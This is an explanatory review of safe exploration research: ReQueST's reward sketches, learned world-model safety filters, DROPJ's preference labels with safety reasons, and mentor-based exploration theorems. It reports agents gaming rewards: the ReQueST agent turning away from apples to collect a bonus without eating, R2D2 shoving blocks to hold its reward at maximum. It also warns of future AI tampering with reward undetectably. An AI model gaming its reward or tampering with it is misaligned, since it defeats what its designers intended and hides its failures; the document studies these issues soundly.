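Twenty contractors worked eight hours each and together recorded 15,000 attempts, about 10 million frames. Their task was mainly to explore and only partly to eat apples. Their instructions were to visit the whole arena, including its edges, and to look at everything from many angles without ever falling or touching a block. The software randomly varied the size of their keyboard movements, because the agent would later be able to move at any speed.

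The work was dull, and the recordings varied in quality. Some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line for a whole attempt. Rahtz and colleagues looked for these recordings by counting how often each person changed what they were doing.

The learned simulator predicts whole pictures from the pictures seen so far and the agent's actions. Training compared its predictions with the recordings up to 150 steps ahead, which helped keep long imagined sequences coherent. The error was measured by the squared difference in each pixel, which favours blurred pictures when the future is uncertain. For example, if an apple is equally likely to be in either of two places, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a half-faded apple in both.

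### Drawing the reward as a curve

To train the reward model, contractors drew reward sketches, a form of feedback that Cabi and colleagues had used with robots in 2020. For each sketch, a contractor watched a 50-frame clip from the learned simulator and drew a curve with the mouse. The height of the curve at each frame showed how well the agent was doing.

The scale runs from −10 to 10. Contractors drew 0 when no apple was visible and 2.5 when one was far away, and raised the curve to 10 as the agent came very close. If the agent got too near the edge or a red block, they drew −10 immediately, even if there was an apple beside it. They could not use values between −10 and 0 to mark partial danger. The reward model learned to predict these heights from single pictures, after they were rescaled to between −1 and 1.

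The first round of feedback used 500 clips of random movement and took eight hours. The second took two hours and used 200 clips, half with a high predicted reward and half with a low one. The original ReQueST needed a separate term to keep its queries realistic. In this version, the software adjusted only the actions, and the learned simulator generated every picture from them, so a query could be unrealistic only where the simulator was wrong.

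The two rounds produced about 25,000 reward values in ten hours, or one every 1.4 seconds. Rahtz and colleagues compared sketches with the original three labels, where "good" applied only to the moment when the agent ate an apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed this, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. With sketches, any clip with an apple in view was informative.

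### The planner and its hand-written bonus

The finished agent uses model predictive control. It generates 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, each of which starts with some turns in one direction and continues straight ahead. The learned simulator imagines the resulting pictures, and each sequence gets the score

$$\hat R = \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1}\,\hat r_k$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward for picture $k$. The agent carries out the first 50 actions of the best sequence, then plans again. At 60 steps a second, it looks 1.7 seconds ahead and then moves for 0.8 seconds without using any new images. Planning was also slow. Even with 50 machines, a 15-second attempt took 15 minutes, which is possible only in a world that waits for the agent.

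With this score alone, the best plan would be to walk up to an apple and stay there, because the reward falls to 0 when the apple disappears. The reward model also can't detect eating, because it takes only one image at a time as input. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a coded rule that gives a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. Standing beside an apple for 100 steps gives a total reward of at most 63 after discounting, which is less than a bonus near the start of a plan.

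The agent sometimes exploited the rule by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The apple went out of view, the predicted reward plummeted, and the agent received the bonus without eating anything. It could then turn back and repeat this.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that the task still depended mainly on the learned reward model, because it would be hard to write a program that calculates the distance to an apple from pixels. This is a fair reply, and the bonus contains no information about danger. But the bonus brings back the problem of the fixed label values in the original ReQueST. A plan loses 1 point for each step near the edge, or at most 63 in total, so a plan in which the agent eats an apple early and then falls can score higher than a safe plan in which it reaches no apple.

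### Fewer falls, but fewer apples

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard model-free algorithm that received a coded reward for each apple and a penalty for each fall. These are the results in the cliff-edge arena:

| Agent | Source of reward | Average apples eaten, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | none | 1 |
| ReQueST with three labels | labels on imagined clips | barely 1 |
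| ReQueST with sketches | curves drawn on imagined clips | 2 |
| R2D2 | coded rewards | 3 |

Even in the best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, depending on the arena, and the resulting agent rarely fell. An agent that moved randomly fell in about half of its test attempts, so avoiding the edge took some skill.

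In the arena with the blocks, R2D2 hardly learned to collect apples. It pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward at the maximum, so eating apples could not increase it. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although it touched the blocks more often than it fell in the other arena, particularly when space was tight.

This comparison is less even than the first. R2D2 received its reward through the blocks and had no penalty for touching them, so it was trained to do what counted as unsafe. ReQueST's reward came from a network that the blocks couldn't affect. The result is good evidence for keeping the source of reward out of the agent's reach, but weaker evidence about how safely each method explores.

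Rahtz and colleagues also tested whether the simulator's training data had to include accidents. They removed every recording that contained one, trained a new simulator, and collected new sketches of the clips it produced. The resulting agent was about as safe as before in both arenas, which is evidence against Shah's objection. The sketching rules help explain this result. Contractors drew −10 when the agent came too close to the edge, so the simulator only had to show the approach correctly, and the recordings contained many approaches.

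The researchers trained more versions of the simulator on different shares of 100,000 recordings to find out how much data it needs. The prediction error fell smoothly as the data grew, roughly following a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. The improvement levelled off at around 100,000 recordings, and the pictures still had faults, so Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the network's design was the main limit. The reward model needed much less data, as the agent stopped improving after about 250 sketches, or less than four hours' work at the contractors' average pace.

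The scaling test measured errors in pixels, which don't translate directly into falls. Its recordings also came from random movement, so collecting them would be dangerous on a real cliff.

### The accidents that remained

All the unsafe events counted during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. If the reduction applied to 900 falls, 45 to 300 would remain, or at most one in every 50 recordings. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and that paying people to be careful would bring the number close to zero. They also suggest recording people who are already doing the task for other reasons, so that the method causes no additional accidents.

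The second suggestion conflicts with the need for recordings made close to the danger, because people rarely go near it in their ordinary work. For a real car, someone would have to drive close to the ditch on purpose many times.

The count also leaves out any falls during the tests used to tune the agent. Rahtz and colleagues found that the reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance, so they chose the model's settings by letting agents act in the environment that stood in for reality. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world task.

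In principle, a team could replace such trials by watching the agent in the learned simulator before deploying it, but these simulators weren't accurate enough and didn't stay coherent for a whole attempt. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences could degrade into a jumble of colours. ReQueST therefore produced a fairly safe agent but no reliable way to confirm its safety in advance.

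The simulator did help explain failures. In one case, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. The researchers looked at the imagined sequences it had rejected and found one that led to the apple, but the reward model had failed to respond to it.

### Dangers that give no warning

ReQueST relies to some extent on near-unsafe states, which a person can recognise as dangerous before any harm occurs, such as a robot being close to a cliff. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a gripper holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and by then it is too late to prevent the damage.

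They offer two partial answers. A team could record a robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the simulator's predictions carry over to porcelain. Or the agent might be safe because it stays close to rewarded behaviour, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. They concede that this doesn't always work. For example, the red blocks stood on the way to the apples, so the agent had to learn to avoid them.

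Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tried something close to the first answer. Their robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, and a fast pull can make a spill unavoidable before any sweets have left the bag. A classifier gives each state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure is already visible. The method then uses a learned simulator to calculate the worst score the robot will reach even if it does its best from now on:

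$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state after action $a$. Suppose nothing has spilled and $\ell(z)$ is 0.4, but even the best action leads to a state with value −0.2. Then $V(z)$ is −0.2, so the robot can't prevent a spill. A filter checks this value and takes control before it becomes negative.

When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter corrected movements that would have spilled the sweets. In the quantitative tests, it reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy that imitated demonstrations. A person doesn't have to notice the danger early, since labels of actual spills are enough. But the recordings have to include failures, which is acceptable with sweets or plastic cups. Failures with porcelain cups would be expensive, and the method can't be used this way if a failure would injure someone.

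Leaving failures out of the training data can be dangerous too. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a simulator on data from a small car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When they used it to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next image. A planner that relies on such predictions can treat the area as harmless.

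This appears to contradict the result from the apple arena, but the two experiments rely on the simulator for different things. The contractors marked the approach to the edge as unsafe, so the agent didn't need to know what followed. The car's filter had to predict what would happen inside the forbidden area. Seo and colleagues treat high epistemic uncertainty as a failure in its own right. They estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble and set a threshold using held-out recordings. The filter then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. It worked in simulation and on a real robot arm that a person was steering in a game of Jenga.

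A learned safety boundary can be wrong even when the training data includes failures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) used 3,000 simulated recordings, 1,286 of them failures, but the simulator's ordinary errors still distorted the boundary. A filter that became more cautious after recent prediction errors had the fewest failures, with a similar success rate.

A person can judge a clip only if the danger is visible. Rahtz and colleagues also warn that a capable future AI might tamper with its reward in ways that nobody can recognise. They expect this problem to require better methods of helping people supervise AI.

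### Simpler ways to use the same people

A team with 15,000 human recordings could train a policy to imitate them without using a simulator. Rahtz and colleagues argue that imitation can only be as good as the demonstrations, whereas planning can improve on them. ReQueST also doesn't need people to do the task, but it needs more data than imitation because the recordings have to cover the whole arena. Their agent ate two apples out of three, so the experiment didn't demonstrate an advantage over human players.

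Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, could use the same sketches if people drew them on real recordings instead of imagined ones. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to use data less efficiently, because people could judge only what had happened. They add that without a simulator, there might be no way to estimate the agent's safety before running it. This second argument is weak, since their own simulators weren't good enough for that either.

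They are most interested in a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning that uses a learned rather than coded constraint. That method would separate danger from reward, so a bonus could not outweigh a fall. They didn't run any of these three comparisons, so the experiment shows that ReQueST can work but doesn't establish that it is the best use of 170 hours of human labour.

### Learned simulators since 2022

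Rahtz and colleagues expected progress in image generation to produce better simulators, and it has, most clearly in games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Its network has 2 billion parameters, 40 times as many as the apple arena simulator, and its pictures have 33 times as many pixels.

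Hafner and colleagues tested it by having a person play inside the simulator, with tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator. It runs at 21 frames a second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than the game itself. The simulator also removes much of the blurring that made the contractors' job difficult. But each prediction uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and small items can still change for no reason.

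The simulator was also good enough to train an agent that had never played the real game. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to reach a diamond, so some of the training transferred over sequences that long. The rewards came from events marked in the recordings, and nobody judged imagined behaviour.

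They also found that when the simulator learned from all the video but received the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, its predictions kept most of their accuracy. In a second test, it received actions from only one of the game's three worlds, which looks very different from the other two. It still achieved 76 to 80 per cent of the accuracy gained from having all the actions. A simulator trained without video of the other two worlds did poorly there. A car company might therefore be able to learn about danger safely by combining safe driving data with footage, without recorded actions, of crashes that other people had already had, although nobody has tested this for safety.

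Progress on physical robots is more modest. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its data. A person gives it pictures of the goal, and it plans actions whose predicted result resembles them. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent, but in a test of grasping alone they succeeded with the box in only 25 per cent.

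V-JEPA 2 predicts compressed features of the scene instead of complete pictures, which saves a lot of computation. It planned one action in 16 seconds, while a planner based on a video generator took 4 minutes. But a person can't judge these features by eye, so ReQueST would need another network to turn them into pictures. Prediction errors also built up over long plans, and the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand. The planner's score measures only the distance to the goal, so it doesn't penalize knocking something over on the way unless the result shows in the final scene.

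Video generators are slower but produce pictures that people can judge. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo to show what a two-armed robot would see after each movement. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. For the best policy, they changed the background or the objects and measured how much its success rate fell. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across these changes, although the predicted rates were too low.

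They then edited dangers into the opening picture and watched what the policy did. The imagined robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed one that had scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team repeated the scenes with props. The apple simulators were too poor to support this kind of test before deployment. The published examples show that the method can find real dangers, but they don't measure how many it misses. The episodes last only eight seconds, objects sometimes appear from nowhere, and people still have to score every video.

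Some current simulators are less sharp than this. In *WAtcher* (2026), a robot's control network also predicts images of the result of its next movement so that a safety monitor can check it. On recordings from a real robot, the predicted images were accurate 0.13 seconds ahead but blurred beyond about 0.3 seconds. Adding them still raised the monitor's accuracy on one set of tests from 75.6 per cent to 81.0 per cent.

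### The full method on a physical robot

Nobody appears to have run the whole ReQueST process on a physical robot, from safe recordings and human judgements of imagined danger to deployment. The 2022 paper called this an important next step. In 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues still described ReQueST as the method closest to their own, which they tested only in car-racing games.

*SafeDojo* (2026) comes nearest. It trains a robot's policy entirely inside a video simulator, where one network estimates whether the robot is completing its task and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two. On a real robot arm, the policy completed 76 per cent of attempts at five tasks, and 70 per cent without a collision. Both figures were the best of the methods compared, but there were few trials.

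SafeDojo gets its examples of danger from a conventional simulator. For each group of tasks, its networks learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained automatically labelled collisions. The data from the real robot consisted of only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. This approach avoids damaging the arm, but it requires a hand-built simulator and a coded test for collisions, which ReQueST was designed to do without.

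## DROPJ: preferences with safety reasons in a learned driving simulator

Kazantzidis and colleagues described DROPJ, short for dream-world reward learning from one-shot preferences and justifications, in July 2026. The dream world is a simulator learned from recordings without rewards, and a justification is the reason for a preference. Like ReQueST, DROPJ uses the recordings, the simulator and a person who can recognise danger, but it changes how the clips are produced and judged. The person drives inside the simulator to produce the clips, so the computer doesn't have to search for informative ones. The person then judges the clips in pairs and says whether each is safe, which lets the reward model treat a preference for safety differently from a preference for speed.

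### A short drive instead of a search for queries

MoP-RL had already replaced ReQueST's labels with comparisons of clips left over from planning. Liu and colleagues tested it against PEBBLE, a model-free method that also learns from comparisons. In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons each, MoP-RL reached the goal in every test after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. But MoP-RL first used 1,000 random runs to learn its simulator, while PEBBLE used only 150 for its initial exploration. MoP-RL therefore needs fewer runs overall only if the same simulator is reused, for example to learn the preferences of several users. The comparisons came from a program that never made mistakes, and Liu and colleagues left safety-critical tasks to future work.

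MoP-RL still alternates between producing clips, asking questions and retraining, so the person has to stay available throughout. DROPJ produces all its clips in one session. Its simulator compresses each 84-by-84-pixel image into 32 numbers and turns every predicted state back into a picture. The person looks at the picture and presses an arrow key, and the simulator predicts the next state.

Ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough for the video game Car Racing. The driver explored freely and deliberately drove onto the grass. By comparison, the best ReQueST model needed 75 synthesised clips, which took the computer about four hours to produce.

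The human drives were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a measure of diversity against 14.4 for ReQueST's clips. ReQueST still covered a few kinds of situation that the driver missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. This is a weak argument in a method meant for safety, because a rare situation can cause an accident. They also suggest training on the human drives first and then running a few rounds of ReQueST's search to fill the gaps, which is a better idea.

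### How a reason changes the label

The software cuts the drives into clips of 20 steps and shows them to a person in random pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person also says which one they prefer, or that they are equally good.

The reward model is trained with the usual formula for comparing two clips, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the person prefers the first clip depends only on the gap between the clips' total rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$:

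$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Each answer becomes a label μ between 0 and 1, where 1 means a full preference for the first clip and 0 a full preference for the second. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mu \log p - (1-\mu)\log(1-p)$$

Ordinary preference learning uses only the labels 0, 0.5 and 1. DROPJ has a separate weight for each reason. With the main setting of 1 for safety and 0.75 for everything else, the labels are:

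| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Preferred clip | Label μ | Reward gap $R_1 - R_2$ that fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | first, without asking | 1 | no limit |
| no | yes | second, without asking | 0 | no limit, in the other direction |
| no | no | neither, without asking | 0.5 | 0 |
| yes | yes | first | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| yes | yes | second | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| yes | yes | neither | 0.5 | 0 |

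The last column follows from the slope of the loss. As the gap between the totals grows, the loss changes at the rate $p - \mu$, so training stops pushing when $p = \mu$. This happens at

$$R_1 - R_2 = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For a label of 0.75, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Training widens the faster of two safe clips' lead only up to that point, and shrinks a larger lead. For a label of 1, training widens the gap however large it already is, though the gradient falls from 0.25 at a gap of 1.1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. Differences in safety can therefore keep growing after differences in speed have levelled off. If every preference had a label of 1, both could grow without limit.

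Kazantzidis and colleagues had already used the same five labels in *How to Train Your Agent* (2022). There, an agent in a small grid world proposed two moves at a time, and a person chose one and added a warning if either was deadly. In 1,000 simulated training runs, an earlier method without warnings averaged 0.07 deaths per run. Adding warnings reduced the average to 0.04, and having the agent also ask about other possible moves after each warning reduced it to 0.02. With conventional Q-learning, the agent died at least 20 times per run.

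Once DROPJ has trained the reward model, it uses model predictive control. The planner simulates 15 manoeuvres of 15 steps each and carries out the first four steps of the one with the highest predicted total reward. In one example, driving straight scored 0.63, a steady right turn scored −1.54, and the best manoeuvre, which turned right for one step and then went straight, scored 0.80.

### Results in Car Racing

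Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with ReQueST and with simpler versions of their own method. They tested each trained model on ten randomly generated tracks of 1,000 steps. The table shows the work behind the best model of each kind:

| Method | Answers | Time spent answering (minutes) | Time spent producing clips (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST, one label per step | 3,675 | 102 | 242 |
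| Human driving, one label per step | 2,205 | 61 | 5 |
| Human driving, preferences | 500 | 62 | 5 |
| DROPJ, preferences with reasons | 500 | 66 | 5 |

Human driving clearly saves time, but the evidence that it also produces a better agent is weaker. When both methods used one label per step, the agent trained on human drives scored higher on average, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The amount of driving on grass did not differ. Switching from labels to preferences helped more, and after 20 minutes of feedback, every version that used preferences scored well above the version that used labels.

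*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the work, reports the effect of the reasons. With both weights at 1, which makes the reasons irrelevant, the car scored 2,423 points and spent 6.3 per cent of its steps on the grass or kerb. With the ordinary weight reduced to 0.75, it scored 2,097 and stayed on the road. It slowed down for bends, whereas the other versions often didn't and briefly left the road or spun. Giving reasons added only about half a second to each answer.

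For comparison, the researchers trained DRQV2, a model-free algorithm for tasks with image inputs, on the game's coded score. It reached about 2,800 points but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning, and it sometimes left the road in the final tests. The score adds ten points for each new patch of road and deducts one for each step on grass, so driving briefly over grass to reach new road can increase the total.

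Ten tracks are too few to establish that DROPJ is safe. Even if the car stays on the road on all ten, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it would leave the road on fewer than about 26 per cent of similar tracks. As in the ReQueST experiments, the researchers also chose the best model and compared settings by testing them, which would be dangerous on a real road.

### Who gave the answers, and how accurate they had to be

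The paper calls these real-user experiments, but its own authors provided the data (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, *README DROPJ DATA*). One person gave the main set of answers, and a second person answered the same questions independently. The second set produced an agent that scored 2,086 and also stayed off the grass, although it drove near the edge slightly more often. The 2022 work had a broader group of users: eight participants each trained a small mobile robot in about five minutes.

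The two people disagreed on 2 per cent of the questions that involved an unsafe clip, not counting those that either person skipped. Of the 600 questions, both skipped 172, because the simulator's pictures contained errors or the right answer was unclear. Many of the unclear cases showed a car near the edge of the road, such as one that veered towards the grass and quickly corrected. The 2 per cent figure therefore leaves out some of the hardest judgements about safety.

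To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers changed 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips. DROPJ's score fell only moderately and the car still rarely touched the grass, because such an error can only move a label between 0.25 and 0.75. Errors about safety harmed performance much more. The agent drove fairly well when up to 10 per cent of those answers were wrong, but could no longer drive properly above 15 per cent. The researchers also tried an ensemble of reward models that flags answers far from its own predictions. It easily caught obvious mistakes, though they tested it only afterwards, on errors they had inserted.

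In DROPJ, a reason changes only the strength of a preference, so the reward model does not learn from it which part of the picture was dangerous. The car coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. The reward model had probably learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) uses reasons more directly. Its method, ReCouPLe, ties a preference to a stated reason such as "avoids collisions", so that the reward model relies less on features that happen to occur alongside that reason. When conditions changed, its reward predictions were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the methods it was compared with.

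### Cars, potholes and grass

A road usually has more than one kind of danger. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore built Obstacle Car Racing, which adds slow-moving cars and potholes that hold the car back. Each hazard has its own weight, and the designer ranks them by severity:

$$w_{\text{car}} \ge w_{\text{pothole}} \ge w_{\text{grass}} \ge w_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The most severe hazard in either clip determines the label. Suppose the car in the left clip hits a pothole and then another car, while the car in the right clip stays safely on the road. The person selects "car" as the reason and prefers the right clip, so the label is $1 - w_{\text{car}}$, regardless of the pothole.

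The version with potholes and cars took more work. The researchers recorded 800 real episodes instead of 600, drove 60 times in the learned simulator and answered 1,500 questions. At about nine seconds each, the answers alone would take nearly four hours. Training the simulator took 42 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 hours for the original game.

When the track had only potholes, reducing the ordinary weight to 0.75 again made the car safer. It also raised the score, because the car got stuck less often. With other cars on the track as well, the benefit was no longer clear. Compared with keeping all the weights at 1, the car hit fewer vehicles but drove over more potholes and more grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that some of the ordinary preferences had also been about safety. The person had marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle it had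 not yet reached, and the lower weight reduced the influence of those preferences.

Adjusting the weights of single hazards worked better. Reducing only the grass weight from 1 to 0.98 produced a car that hit no other vehicles and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more often. Reducing the weights for potholes and cars almost eliminated driving on grass but increased collisions. Such a small change may matter because, under the formula for the reward gap, a gap of 3.9 satisfies a label of 0.98, but no finite gap satisfies a label of 1.

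The hazards also affect one another. Reducing only the weight for cars made the agent hit more potholes as well, because collisions pushed it into them. Lowering one weight can therefore make the agent less safe in a way that the ranking doesn't predict.

### What the theorem proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The theorem requires only that the safety weight exceed the ordinary weight and that both exceed 0.5. The proof compares how strongly the two kinds of answer affect the reward model in training. When the model predicts no preference ($p = 0.5$), a safety label of 1 has an effect of strength 0.5, and an ordinary label of 0.75 has an effect of strength 0.25.

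This argument concerns the slope of the loss near the start of training, and it gives no limit on how often the finished agent will leave the road. Later in training, once $p$ is above 0.875, the ordinary label produces the steeper slope, but in the direction that shrinks the gap. The argument also does not account for errors in the simulator or for a planner that considers only 15 manoeuvres.

The conference paper's own results show that the condition is not enough:

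| Ordinary weight | Safety weight | Average score | Steps on grass or kerb (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1,082 | 21.4 |

The last two settings satisfy the theorem's condition, but both cars drove on the grass far more than the car whose weights gave safety no priority. With a safety weight of 0.9, the reward gap stops growing at about 2.2, only twice the gap for an ordinary preference. The safe result seems to depend on setting the safety weight to exactly 1.

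Even then, danger and progress count toward the same total, so a plan that crosses the grass can still score highest if the reward model predicts enough progress from it, as in ReQueST. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) instead treats safety as a separate constraint, which it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier. It learns a policy directly from recorded behaviour and human feedback.

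The neutral label also keeps the reward model from learning which of two unsafe clips is worse. If one car briefly touches the kerb and another drives deep into the grass, the label of 0.5 trains the model to give both clips the same total reward. Comparisons with safe clips only teach it that both are bad. The version with several hazards can rank a collision below a drive on the grass, because the person names the worst hazard and then chooses a clip.

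The rules also told the person to skip any pair in which one car was returning to the road and the other was staying on the grass or driving onto it. The agent therefore gets no direct evidence that returning is better, even though it needs this information once the car has left the road.

### The accidents in the recordings

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe their method as "completely safe during training", because the agent learns only inside the simulator. This is true of the agent's own behaviour but, as with ReQueST, doesn't cover the recordings. They say the recordings should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. For Car Racing, they drove the 600 episodes themselves, mostly safely but sometimes unsafely on purpose.

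By contrast, DRQV2's 50,000 steps on the grass include all its training in the game. The recordings are 1,000 steps each, or 600,000 steps in total. If one in twelve of those steps had been on the grass, the recordings would have matched DRQV2's total. The real share was probably much lower, since most of the driving was careful, but a fair comparison would have to include the recorded steps on the grass.

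DROPJ may work with far fewer recordings. A simulator trained on only 25 episodes could barely reproduce bends, yet DROPJ's score and safety declined only slightly. With ten episodes, the car could hardly drive. Obstacle Car Racing generally needed more recordings, so this reduction may not be possible on a busier road.

For dangers with no harmless version, such as a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose treating states close to the edge as unsafe. A person can then record the approach without going over, as the contractors did in the apple arena. The driver must still know where the edge is and be able to stop in time.

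## Asking a mentor: what can be proved when mistakes cannot be undone

A driver who knows where a cliff edge is can record it safely for DROPJ. An agent with no recordings, simulator or written rule has to find the edge during its only attempt at the task, and a fall is permanent. Most research on this case consists of theorems about what any agent could achieve.

### Why thorough exploration ends badly

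Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to do well eventually in any world. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and never restarts. Its world can be any process whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including one that contains traps or changes over time. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world ν, with probability 1,

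$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0$$

Here $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ is the expected discounted future reward of policy π after the history $h_t$, scaled to between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. The requirement is weak, because an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no policy could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. In such a world, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

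If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation. A capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself, so it can't lose that ability without losing most of its others. They compare such an agent to a psychiatric patient who can't be trusted with a pen.

To see why the theorem holds, imagine a robot that keeps passing a ledge, where each jump has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking it. Suppose it jumps three times and then never again. Now imagine a second world that is identical until the fourth jump, after which every reward is 1. The robot's experience is the same in both worlds, so it also stops after three jumps in the second. Each time it passes the ledge there without jumping, it gets less than the 1 that a fourth jump would have been worth, so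 it is not optimal in that world, which contradicts the definition.

The same argument rules out any other final number of jumps, so the robot must keep jumping forever. Its chance of surviving $n$ jumps is $0.99^n$, which is about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand jumps and approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

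The theorem doesn't predict when the destruction will happen. It also assumes that the agent takes every computable world seriously, however far-fetched, and a designer can drop this requirement.

An ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs every possible world by its probability, can also decide to stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 after that. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Testing it again would then lose more reward than it could be expected to gain. Such an agent may miss something valuable, so Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor.

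### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each possible world and each possible mentor policy, and it defers to the mentor more often when it predicts that the mentor's actions will change those probabilities a lot. They prove that Mentee's chance of deferring approaches zero and that, in the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

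Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is safe only when it is exploring. While following its own plan, it can still walk into a trap if it has drawn the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

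*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent can hand any decision to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extended the protection to the agent's own plans. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. Suppose it has four models and two possible routes:

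| Model | Probability | Value of the shortcut | Value of the main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent keeps A and B and takes the shortcut, whose worst value under those models is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it also keeps C, so it takes the main road. With β = 0.99, it keeps all four models, so both routes have a worst value of zero and the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers when it draws a world and a mentor policy at random from its beliefs and the mentor would earn clearly more under them.

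Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened before. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

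$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The agent gives it probability $w(\mu_E)$ at the start. Until $E$ happens, the data can't distinguish $\mu_E$ from the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore probably keeps $\mu_E$ among its models, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero.

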